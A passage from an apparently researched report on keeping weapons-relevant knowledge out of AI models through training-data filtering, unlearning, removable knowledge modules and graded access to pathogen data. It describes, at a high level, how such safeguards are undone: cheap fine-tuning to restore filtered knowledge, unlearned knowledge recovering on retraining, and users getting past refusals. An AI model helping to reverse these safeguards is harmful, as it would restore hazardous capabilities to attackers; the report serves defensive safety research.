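The team then had Claude rewrite the removed papers with errors and added the results to the training data to teach the models false information. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test.

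The main limit of filtering is that models can still use **information supplied by the user**. In a further test of 1,000 questions, the researchers sometimes gave the models a short scientific summary containing the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, partly made up for this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

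In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues thought this weakness might not matter much, since someone with a search tool good enough to find the information could simply read it. O'Brien, one of the two lead authors, has changed his mind. He writes that he reasoned too much from the chatbots of the time (O'Brien 2026). He can program, but AI agents that automate his experiments still help him enormously, so a model can be useful even for work a person could do alone. He now worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution.

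### What it costs to reverse a filter

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) mostly study biological models. They also estimate that undoing the filter on O'Brien's language model, from *Deep Ignorance* a year earlier, would cost less than $100, based on about ten hours of one specialised chip at $5 an hour.

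A filter can be highly tamper-resistant by current standards and still cost less than $100 to reverse, because resistance is measured relative to other safeguards. Most of those safeguards can be defeated in several hundred steps, which would cost a few dollars at most at the same price per step. Filtering can make an attack more than ten times as expensive and still leave it within almost anyone's budget. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands.

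The estimate covers only computing power. It assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of documents, and O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining one to be the real obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless. A dangerous collection might need rarer expertise. Maiwald and colleagues add that some people would not know how to fine-tune a language model.

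Maiwald and colleagues describe their figure as the cost of reversing the safeguard, but the filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one after the attack they priced. Full recovery could therefore cost more. Even at ten times the price, though, computing would cost about $500, so this correction matters less than the assumption about data.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested two of the same models and argue that much of the measured resistance may not come from the missing data.

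EleutherAI distinguishes resistance from robustness. It does not expect a filter's effects to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hopes that resistance will be enough against people who have little data. That seems reasonable for a lone novice, who would have to find and recognise the right documents before teaching them to a model. It is much less reassuring about an organised group. Because people can copy models freely, a single group that restores the knowledge could pass the altered model on to others who could never have restored it themselves.

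### Filtering words instead of documents

A document-level filter keeps or removes whole documents, but useful and unwanted passages often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. To remove those phrases, a document-level filter would also have to discard a lot of harmless English.

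They tested a finer approach that filters individual tokens. A classifier judges each token in its context, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from one in a computer. In the stricter version, the software replaces unwanted tokens with a blank marker and the model does not learn to predict them. Because small models have too little knowledge of weapons to give a clear result, the researchers used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

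The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, and the researchers saw no loss in more distant subjects.

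Rathi and Radford separately fine-tuned the models on medical papers to measure how hard it is to put the knowledge back, which the factor of 7,000 does not directly measure. In the largest models, undoing the stricter form of token filtering took nearly nine times as much text as undoing document filtering.

This experiment also addressed a common worry that a model needs to know about a danger to refuse to discuss it. When the researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones, the strictly token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and also refused many ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. It was worse at telling branches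 of medicine apart, so token filtering may not suit a developer who wants different rules for different parts of a subject.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL filtered the training data but also used some of the removed documents during pretraining. At intervals, they updated the model to make it worse at predicting these documents, then resumed ordinary training on the filtered data. This was meant to counteract what the model might still learn about the subject from the remaining documents.

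Their models ranged from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, and they too used medicine as the unwanted subject. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
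| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with every increase in model size. The absolute amounts are still tiny, since restoring the knowledge took about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, roughly the length of one novel, and about two million after suppression, or twenty novels. Glarou and Jaggi report that every method they tested failed within the attacks they ran.

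Suppression also appears to work less well on questions than on text prediction. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed models still scored lower on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but they ended up level with the token-filtered models. Each result comes from a single pretraining run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The figures in the table are very different from those in *Deep Ignorance*, where 300 million tokens were not enough for filtered models to catch up with unfiltered ones. One reason may be that the studies used different measures. A model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. The models and subjects differed too. Even the two studies of medicine had different results,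 with token filtering nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models but only about twice as resistant in Glarou and Jaggi's. There is no standard test of tamper resistance, so figures from different studies can't safely be compared.

### Objections to filtering

The most obvious objection to filtering is that it removes useful scientific knowledge. To limit this loss, *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving hazardous knowledge in the model but marking hazardous sentences during a later stage of pretraining, so that the model can learn to recognise the subject and refuse. This would preserve more science, but anyone who got past the refusals could still reach the hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier family of methods that label training data instead of removing it. Marking therefore seems better suited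 to closed models than to open-weight ones.

A developer of closed models could also offer two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the general public and a complete one for trusted users. EleutherAI suggests keeping a single filtered model and giving trusted scientists access to a separate library of sensitive documents. The model's ability to use supplied information would then be an advantage. Both ideas depend on checking who the users are. Another approach with the same aim is to put sensitive knowledge into parts of the model that a developer can remove.

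**Entangled knowledge** makes it hard to remove only the dangerous part. If a filter removes only documents about weapons, the model still learns the ordinary biology and chemistry that an attacker would also need. Removing enough of that too makes the model much less useful to students and scientists. The experiments on filtering out medicine give some idea of how much other knowledge is lost. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions, even though biology was the subject they most wanted to protect.

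A model with good general scientific knowledge might also reconstruct the missing dangerous knowledge from first principles. Readers of O'Brien's posts raised this objection and added that the model would use the same reasoning that makes it valuable. None of the four experiments tested whether a model could do this, and their models were probably too weak to. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models improve.

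Still, weapons knowledge may be better suited to filtering than many other things developers would like to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without the model learning any particular fact.

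**Proxy tests** may make filters look better than they are. *Deep Ignorance* took its search words from the same collection of papers that supplied the exam questions, so the filter was well matched to the exam. A developer trying to remove real weapons knowledge would have no such guide to everything that matters. Medicine is an even more distant proxy, because it is a large field with its own journals and textbooks, whereas knowledge useful for weapons is scattered across several subjects and hard to define. None of the experiments measured uplift.

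The other weakness of the evidence is that it comes from small models. The largest in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while Reflection's Beam has 501 billion, more than 70 times as many. Researchers use small models because they have to train each one from scratch, usually several times with different filters.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model was smaller still, and they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few dangerous documents that the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. Nobody has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at the size of today's leading systems.

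Some critics object to the filtering tools themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety techniques can serve censorship, notes that software for removing weapons knowledge could equally remove information about historical events or political views. Anyone who filters a public dataset could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a reason for companies to be open about what they remove, but openness conflicts with the wish to keep the details of a weapons filter private.

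### What developers disclose

Many leading companies say they filter training data for safety, but few say how. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, according to the model card cited in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025). EleutherAI complained that no company had described its methods, how much data it removed, or how filtering affected its models' abilities. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that companies withhold these details for competitive reasons and because they fear copyright claims.

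Reflection describes the filtering for Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026, as a safety measure, but the categories it lists are duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It says that filters designed for individual harms will follow. Reflection does not report a filter for CBRN knowledge, though its general filters may still have removed some weapons-related material.

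The Chinese company Moonshot AI was more specific, though about hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the model's training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the company announced the measure in October 2026, along with plans to publish the parameters of the model, which is in the three-trillion-parameter class. O'Brien thinks the results from Moonshot's own tests look weak. The case shows that a developer is willing to filter the training data of a very large open-weight model for safety, but it is not evidence about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge.

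Companies could disclose more without helping attackers. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, the share of documents they removed and the effect on test scores, but withheld the removed documents. Training a second copy of a leading model on unfiltered data to measure the effect of filtering would be very expensive, but a company could train a pair of smaller models, as Anthropic did, and publish the comparison.

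## Removing or isolating knowledge inside a model

A developer who filters training data must choose what to exclude before training starts, and the resulting model lacks that knowledge for every user. Two other approaches include the dangerous material in the training data. With unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to lose what it knows about a subject. With isolation, the developer steers that knowledge into a separate part of the model during pretraining and can delete that part later.

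Unlearning takes much less compute because it works on existing models and needs no new pretraining run, but most research since 2024 suggests that it hides more knowledge than it erases. Isolation has done better in tests, but only in fairly small models.

### How unlearning works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* partly to give unlearning research a common target. The first version had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and none on radiological or nuclear weapons. The version researchers now use has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026), and more than half of them concern cybersecurity.

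Before publication, specialists removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive, and Li and colleagues used these for a private check. Two models scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is evidence that a proxy test can represent more dangerous knowledge, though only for multiple-choice questions in biology.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which fine-tunes a model to reduce a combined penalty:

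total penalty = penalty on the unwanted subject + α × penalty on everything else

The penalty on the unwanted subject falls as the model's internal signals shift towards those it produces when told it is a novice. The penalty on everything else rises if the model processes ordinary text differently. A larger α protects general ability but leaves more of the unwanted knowledge.

CUT lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But a smaller model also lost knowledge of introductory virology, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

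They also reported that the removal was robust. An automated attack that took fewer than 50 steps to get answers from the original model had still not succeeded after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. However, they tried this on only two questions, and the attack did not involve retraining the model.

### Hidden or erased?

A model that stops answering questions may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell the difference. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if accuracy on the remaining facts recovers, the model must still have contained them.

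The researchers compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy ÷ original model's accuracy

For knowledge learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, including RMU, a close relative of CUT that later papers also credit to Li and colleagues. This result covers unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

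The figure includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the model would have recovered about 79% of its original margin over guessing, which would still be most of the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining does not organise a model so that a capability can be cleanly removed afterwards. In their medical experiments, filtering was ten times as resistant to retraining as a leading unlearning method. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods suppress a model's answers while its internal signals still carry the knowledge.

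Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 methods and examined changes inside the models as well as their answers. In a model with eight billion parameters, three methods changed almost nothing, and four damaged the model's general abilities as well. Another four looked selective from the model's answers, but internally they affected neighbouring subjects at least as much as the target. Only RMU concentrated its internal changes on the target, but it still cut accuracy by 28% in neighbouring subjects such as college biology, compared with 48% on the target questions.

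When Ataee and Triantafillou retrained the models, the one treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, most of what it had lost. The badly damaged models regained almost nothing, because they had lost the general abilities they needed. A test that checked only whether dangerous knowledge returned would therefore rank a badly damaged model among the safest.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar trade-off across the field. Attackers have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps, and the methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a method that prevented a seven-billion-parameter model from recovering its knowledge of WMDP biology. However, it measures success by the share of questions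 the model gets wrong, which would also be high for a model that had lost its general abilities, so the result needs independent tests of both general ability and resistance to other attacks.

Even erasing knowledge completely would not guarantee that a model resists tampering. Rosati and colleagues point out that two models can hold equally little information about a subject and still differ in how quickly they learn it.

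Unlearning may still be useful in closed models, the main concern of Li and colleagues, because outsiders can't freely retrain them. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a closed model could also apply unlearning again before deploying the result. But hidden knowledge remains a weakness even in closed models, since Deeb and Roger cite work in which people got a model treated with RMU to reveal harmful information without retraining it.

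### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Isolating knowledge during training avoids having to find it after it has spread through a model. In ordinary training, quantities called gradients determine how each parameter changes after every batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed blocking some of these changes depending on the text's subject, so that specific parts of the model learn the subjects chosen for them.

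Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, let biology articles adjust only that part, and set it to zero after training. Retraining the model to its original level in biology then took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as after strict data filtering and seven times as much as after RMU. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

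Isolation can also limit what a model learns from dangerous documents that a classifier misses, whereas with filtering the whole model learns from them. Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled when training a small bilingual model, and most of what the model learned from that text still went into the part reserved for Spanish. After they deleted that part, the rest of the model had learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as it normally would from about one million. This is probably because the reserved part, once it specialises in a subject, responds most strongly to further text on that subject.

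A related method works at a much finer scale. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and could switch off each article separately. Each article used its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000. Switching off an article removed facts found only there and kept facts that other articles also contained. The method therefore suits copyright or privacy complaints better than weapons knowledge, where a dangerous fact should disappear completely even if several papers contain it. A developer could instead group documents by topic, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. Their removal of the books resisted retraining that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

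### How GRAM works

The most developed version of isolation is GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The software company AE Studio developed it in collaboration with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method. It has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer adds small groups of neurons to every layer of the model. Together, the groups for one category of dual-use text, such as virology, form a module.
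2. When the model reads general text, its general parameters learn as usual. Occasionally the software also switches on a random module, so that general ability doesn't come to depend on which modules are present.
3. When the model reads virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the next token. The virology module always learns from the result, while the software freezes the general parameters for some or all of this text.
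4. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module. A version for general release would have the dual-use modules switched off.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general parameters as frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiment on realistic data, however, they learned from about half of the dual-use batches. Freezing them every time isolates a subject better but reduces general ability somewhat, because they can no longer learn useful language and reasoning from the specialist text.

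Four modules, each either on or off, give 16 possible configurations. One training run produces all of them, whereas filtering would need 16 separate runs. Roland and colleagues mainly compared five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. They also switched on all four modules together, and the model did as well in virology as with the virology module alone.

### What the three tests found

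Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model performs as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it performs as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. A good method keeps the ratio near 1 for general text and retained subjects, and as low as possible for removed subjects.

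**Children's stories** provided the simplest test. The researchers trained models with 26 million parameters on two million computer-generated stories and gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. The table shows the average compute ratios, including the result of retraining on the removed topics.

| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
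| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM closely matched filtering, but retraining almost completely reversed unlearning. Models still score well above zero on removed topics because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other children's story.

**Scientific and technical text** made the test more realistic. Models with 800 million parameters learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and a rare programming language. GRAM again removed knowledge of a subject about as well as filtering did, with little loss of general ability. It produced the five configurations with the computation of one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

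A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small removable adapter for each subject, did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when several subjects were active together and when the researchers removed half of the labels that identify each text's subject. In the missing-label test, which used models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or adapters. However, the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier probably misses the same unusual kinds of document repeatedly. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

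Roland and colleagues tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects, but the researchers note that in absolute terms they were still better at those subjects than smaller models.

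Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this was partly due to the test's design. The simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of the text on that subject used to train the smallest ordinary model, but only about 0.2% of that used to train the largest. The attack on O'Brien's filtered models used hundreds of times as much text. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the knowledge.

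The two largest sizes had only one run each. At five billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attributed to a change in their training procedure. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using gradient routing in adapters added to an already trained model with 32 billion parameters, so it does not show that isolation works during pretraining at that size.

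Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so. The tests measured only how well models predict text. Nobody has measured whether deleting a module makes a model less helpful to someone planning a weapon, or whether the separation lasts through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Full and reduced versions

If isolation worked in a leading model, its developer could offer the public a reduced version and give vetted researchers the modules they need. Li and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2024, to give most users an unlearned model and approved users the original. GRAM would also let the developer grant access by subject. A vaccine laboratory could have virology without nuclear physics or cybersecurity, so wrongly approving it would expose only virology.

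A user who got past the reduced version's refusals would have access to less of the dangerous knowledge. But the developer would still have the complete model, and anyone who stole it would get every module. For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the dual-use modules before publishing the parameters. The published model would then have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a filtered model, including the ability to use information that a user supplies.

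Roland and colleagues posted a version of their work on LessWrong, where a reader objected that models may work out the missing knowledge, as others had said of filtering. A reply argued that GRAM would still help, because a closed model's developer could monitor the material a user supplies, and reconstructing knowledge takes more computing than already having it. Monitoring would not help with an open-weight model, and the extra computing would matter less as models became more capable.

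Isolation has the same problem as filtering, because some dangerous knowledge may be inseparable from general science. GRAM sorts text by subject, not by danger, and its virology module learned from ordinary research papers. Deleting such a module from the public version would remove much of what medical students and doctors need, and most of them would be using that version. Chemistry may be harder still. Li and colleagues wrote questions to measure hazardous chemical knowledge but did not try to make a model unlearn it, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

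## Withholding data from specialised biological models

A company that runs a chatbot can filter training data, teach the model to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Developers of specialised biological models have fewer options. A user enters a sequence or structure and gets back a prediction or a new design without having to explain what the work is for, so there is no conversation in which the model could refuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that techniques for making language models behave as intended transfer poorly to biological ones.

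Most of these models are also small and open-weight. Because they learn mainly from biological data, they are easier to train, share and alter than leading language models, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). An analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* counted 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers do not seem to have kept the riskier tools closed.

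*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) points out that most biological models pose no substantial risk. Many are valuable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might change and to speed up vaccine development. Researchers have also used models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has shown a new AI-designed human pathogen working in laboratory tests.

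### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

Developers who want to publish a biological model have mostly tried to make it safer by leaving out some of its training data. ESM3 generates proteins, and its makers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the public version, ESM3-open. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on about nine trillion base pairs, the paired letters of the genetic code. Its makers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Euronews (2026) reports that they cited ethical and safety risks and wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons".

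This kind of filtering is simpler than filtering text, because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

Both exclusions weakened the models where their makers intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3-open did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, and that Evo 2 did poorly at predictions about viruses that infect humans. When this safeguard works, vaccine researchers lose the same abilities.

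The developers had to decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of that paper, wrote on LinkedIn that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess. Researchers quoted by Bettelheim and Owens say that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

In 2025 a group that included Pannu showed that further training on the excluded kind of data gave Evo 2 a modest ability to make predictions about a human virus. But nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the group could not measure how much of the ability lost through filtering it had restored.

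### How much exclusion removes

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, SecureBio or the University of Oxford, filled that gap in October 2026 by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and came in five sizes from eight million to three billion parameters. Every model got the same amount of training.

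The researchers defined nested categories of viral protein, so each broader filter removed everything the narrower ones did. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, about 4.8% of the database. The narrowest filter they trained with removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

They then gave the models three kinds of test:

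- filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence
- predicting how mutations change what a protein does, checked against laboratory measurements
- predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other once it folds

Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, and the loss grew with model size. On the first task, models of every size got worse. On folding, the loss appeared in models with 150 million parameters or more and reached 2.8 percentage points in the largest. On mutations, the loss was statistically significant only in the two largest sizes.

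The mutation results also show why the loss grew with model size. The researchers scored each model by how closely its ranking of mutations matched the laboratory's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the two scores rose almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. Models normally improve as they get larger, but filtering prevented most of that improvement on viral proteins.

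The filters barely changed performance on other proteins in the first two tasks, and in folding, performance rose slightly at some sizes. Filtering was more selective here than in the experiments on language models, where removing medical text also removed some knowledge of biology.

Broader filters reduced the models' abilities more, but with diminishing returns. For the models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest, but reduced ability on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. The difference between the filters' effects grew with model size, so a broad filter might be more useful to a developer of a much larger model.

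These results come from one family of models, with one training run per model. Even without filtering, this family is weaker than its competitors on viral proteins. The models also had less training than the original ESM-2, and the researchers think longer training would have made filtering more effective. None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark yet connects scores like these to biological risk.

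### Eighty dollars

The team then trained the filtered models further on the withheld data and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered ones. The computing cost a few cents for the smallest models, about $15 for those with 650 million parameters, and between $47 and $79 for those with three billion. Average performance recovered, though a few individual results remained below the unfiltered level.

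A price in dollars is a useful measure of durability because it can be compared with what an attacker could afford. It can also be compared with the cost of training the model:

relative durability = computing needed to undo the filter ÷ computing needed to train the model

For the largest model, a developer who relies on the filter is relying on a barrier that costs at most about 0.4% as much as the model itself.

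The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That may be optimistic, because even if the cost rose with the square of a model's size, restoring one ten times as large would cost less than $8,000, which is too much for some lone individuals but not for an organised group.

The figure is close to the estimate of under $100 for the filtered language model in *Deep Ignorance*, but it is more worrying because an attacker could find the data more easily. Most of the relevant protein data is already in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding it from their estimate. Lack of skill is also an obstacle, but it may not last. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that filtering will not withstand AI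 agents that can do the programming for a user.

Withholding public data from a model delays misuse more than it prevents it. The delay has some value, because the published model is less capable and a careless or unskilled user may not add the missing data. But filtering out public data is a poor reason to treat a model as safe to publish, and AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited their filtering to justify open releases.

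Developers could instead control who gets the model, or someone could control who gets the data. The experiment somewhat supports controlling the data. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those groups and did not readily make up the loss by learning from other viruses. A model without the right data seems to lack the ability, at least at the sizes tested, and more computing power alone would not restore it.

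### Proposals for graded access

Several groups proposed such controls in 2026. Bloomfield and colleagues published the most detailed plan in February and set out a version in the journal *Science*. The plan sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model might learn from them. Despite the similar name, BDLs are unrelated to laboratory safety levels.

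| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of the user's identity |
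| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where data stay on a secure system instead of being downloaded. Researchers would send in programs to analyse the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. A model trained there on the most hazardous data could not leave in raw form. English health researchers already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records, but existing systems do not handle large AI training runs.

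The plan covers only newly created data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that promotes similar controls, explains that removing data that are already public would probably be futile and could harm the research and public health systems that depend on them. Yassif adds that most of the data needed to train future biological models do not exist yet, so there is still time to decide how to share them.

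Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a local committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would bind private companies, unlike many US research policies, which apply only to institutions that take government money. If Congress did not act, funding agencies could start by setting their own rules.

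Many of these details respond to earlier failures. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal.

Other proposals would control how models are trained or who can use them. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* would require a review of risks and benefits before anyone trains a model that uses sensitive data or is likely to have a dangerous ability. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose tiers of access to the models, which would also allow oversight of how people use them. NTI, which published the framework in January, plans to define the tiers and build a demonstration.

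Some advocates think controlled access could help science. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that US biological data sit in separate collections that don't work together, and proposes managed access as part of a better system. Bloomfield and colleagues add that if access to the data needed to undo a filter were controlled, developers could publish filtered models with less worry.

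Controlling data has considerable support, though that support is easy to overstate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. But Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed data controls, and Yassif, who signed the statement, describes it as a call for a wide range of measures.

### What scientists object to

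Restrictions on data could slow research, which matters most during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia author who admires the BDL proposal, is a thought experiment about applying it in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Vaccine developers used the genome and later laboratory studies to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that laboratory work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

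The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but someone would have to decide that one had begun. In January 2020 that decision would have fallen to an expert panel that might not yet have met, and it would have concerned a virus whose reach was unknown. BDL-1, if read literally, would also have covered the first genome of the virus. The objection is strong, but changing the rules could address it. For instance, restrictions could lift automatically when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of illness, and the decision could be reviewed afterwards.

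How much data to restrict is a harder problem. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that keeping large amounts of data out of AI training is impractical and more likely to hinder research. The BDL plan is meant to avoid this by leaving nearly all data open, but a narrow restriction works only if models cannot learn the same things from unrestricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models can already predict how well viruses will thrive using only their sequences, without the more detailed laboratory data that the upper levels are meant to protect. They write that the framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequence data.

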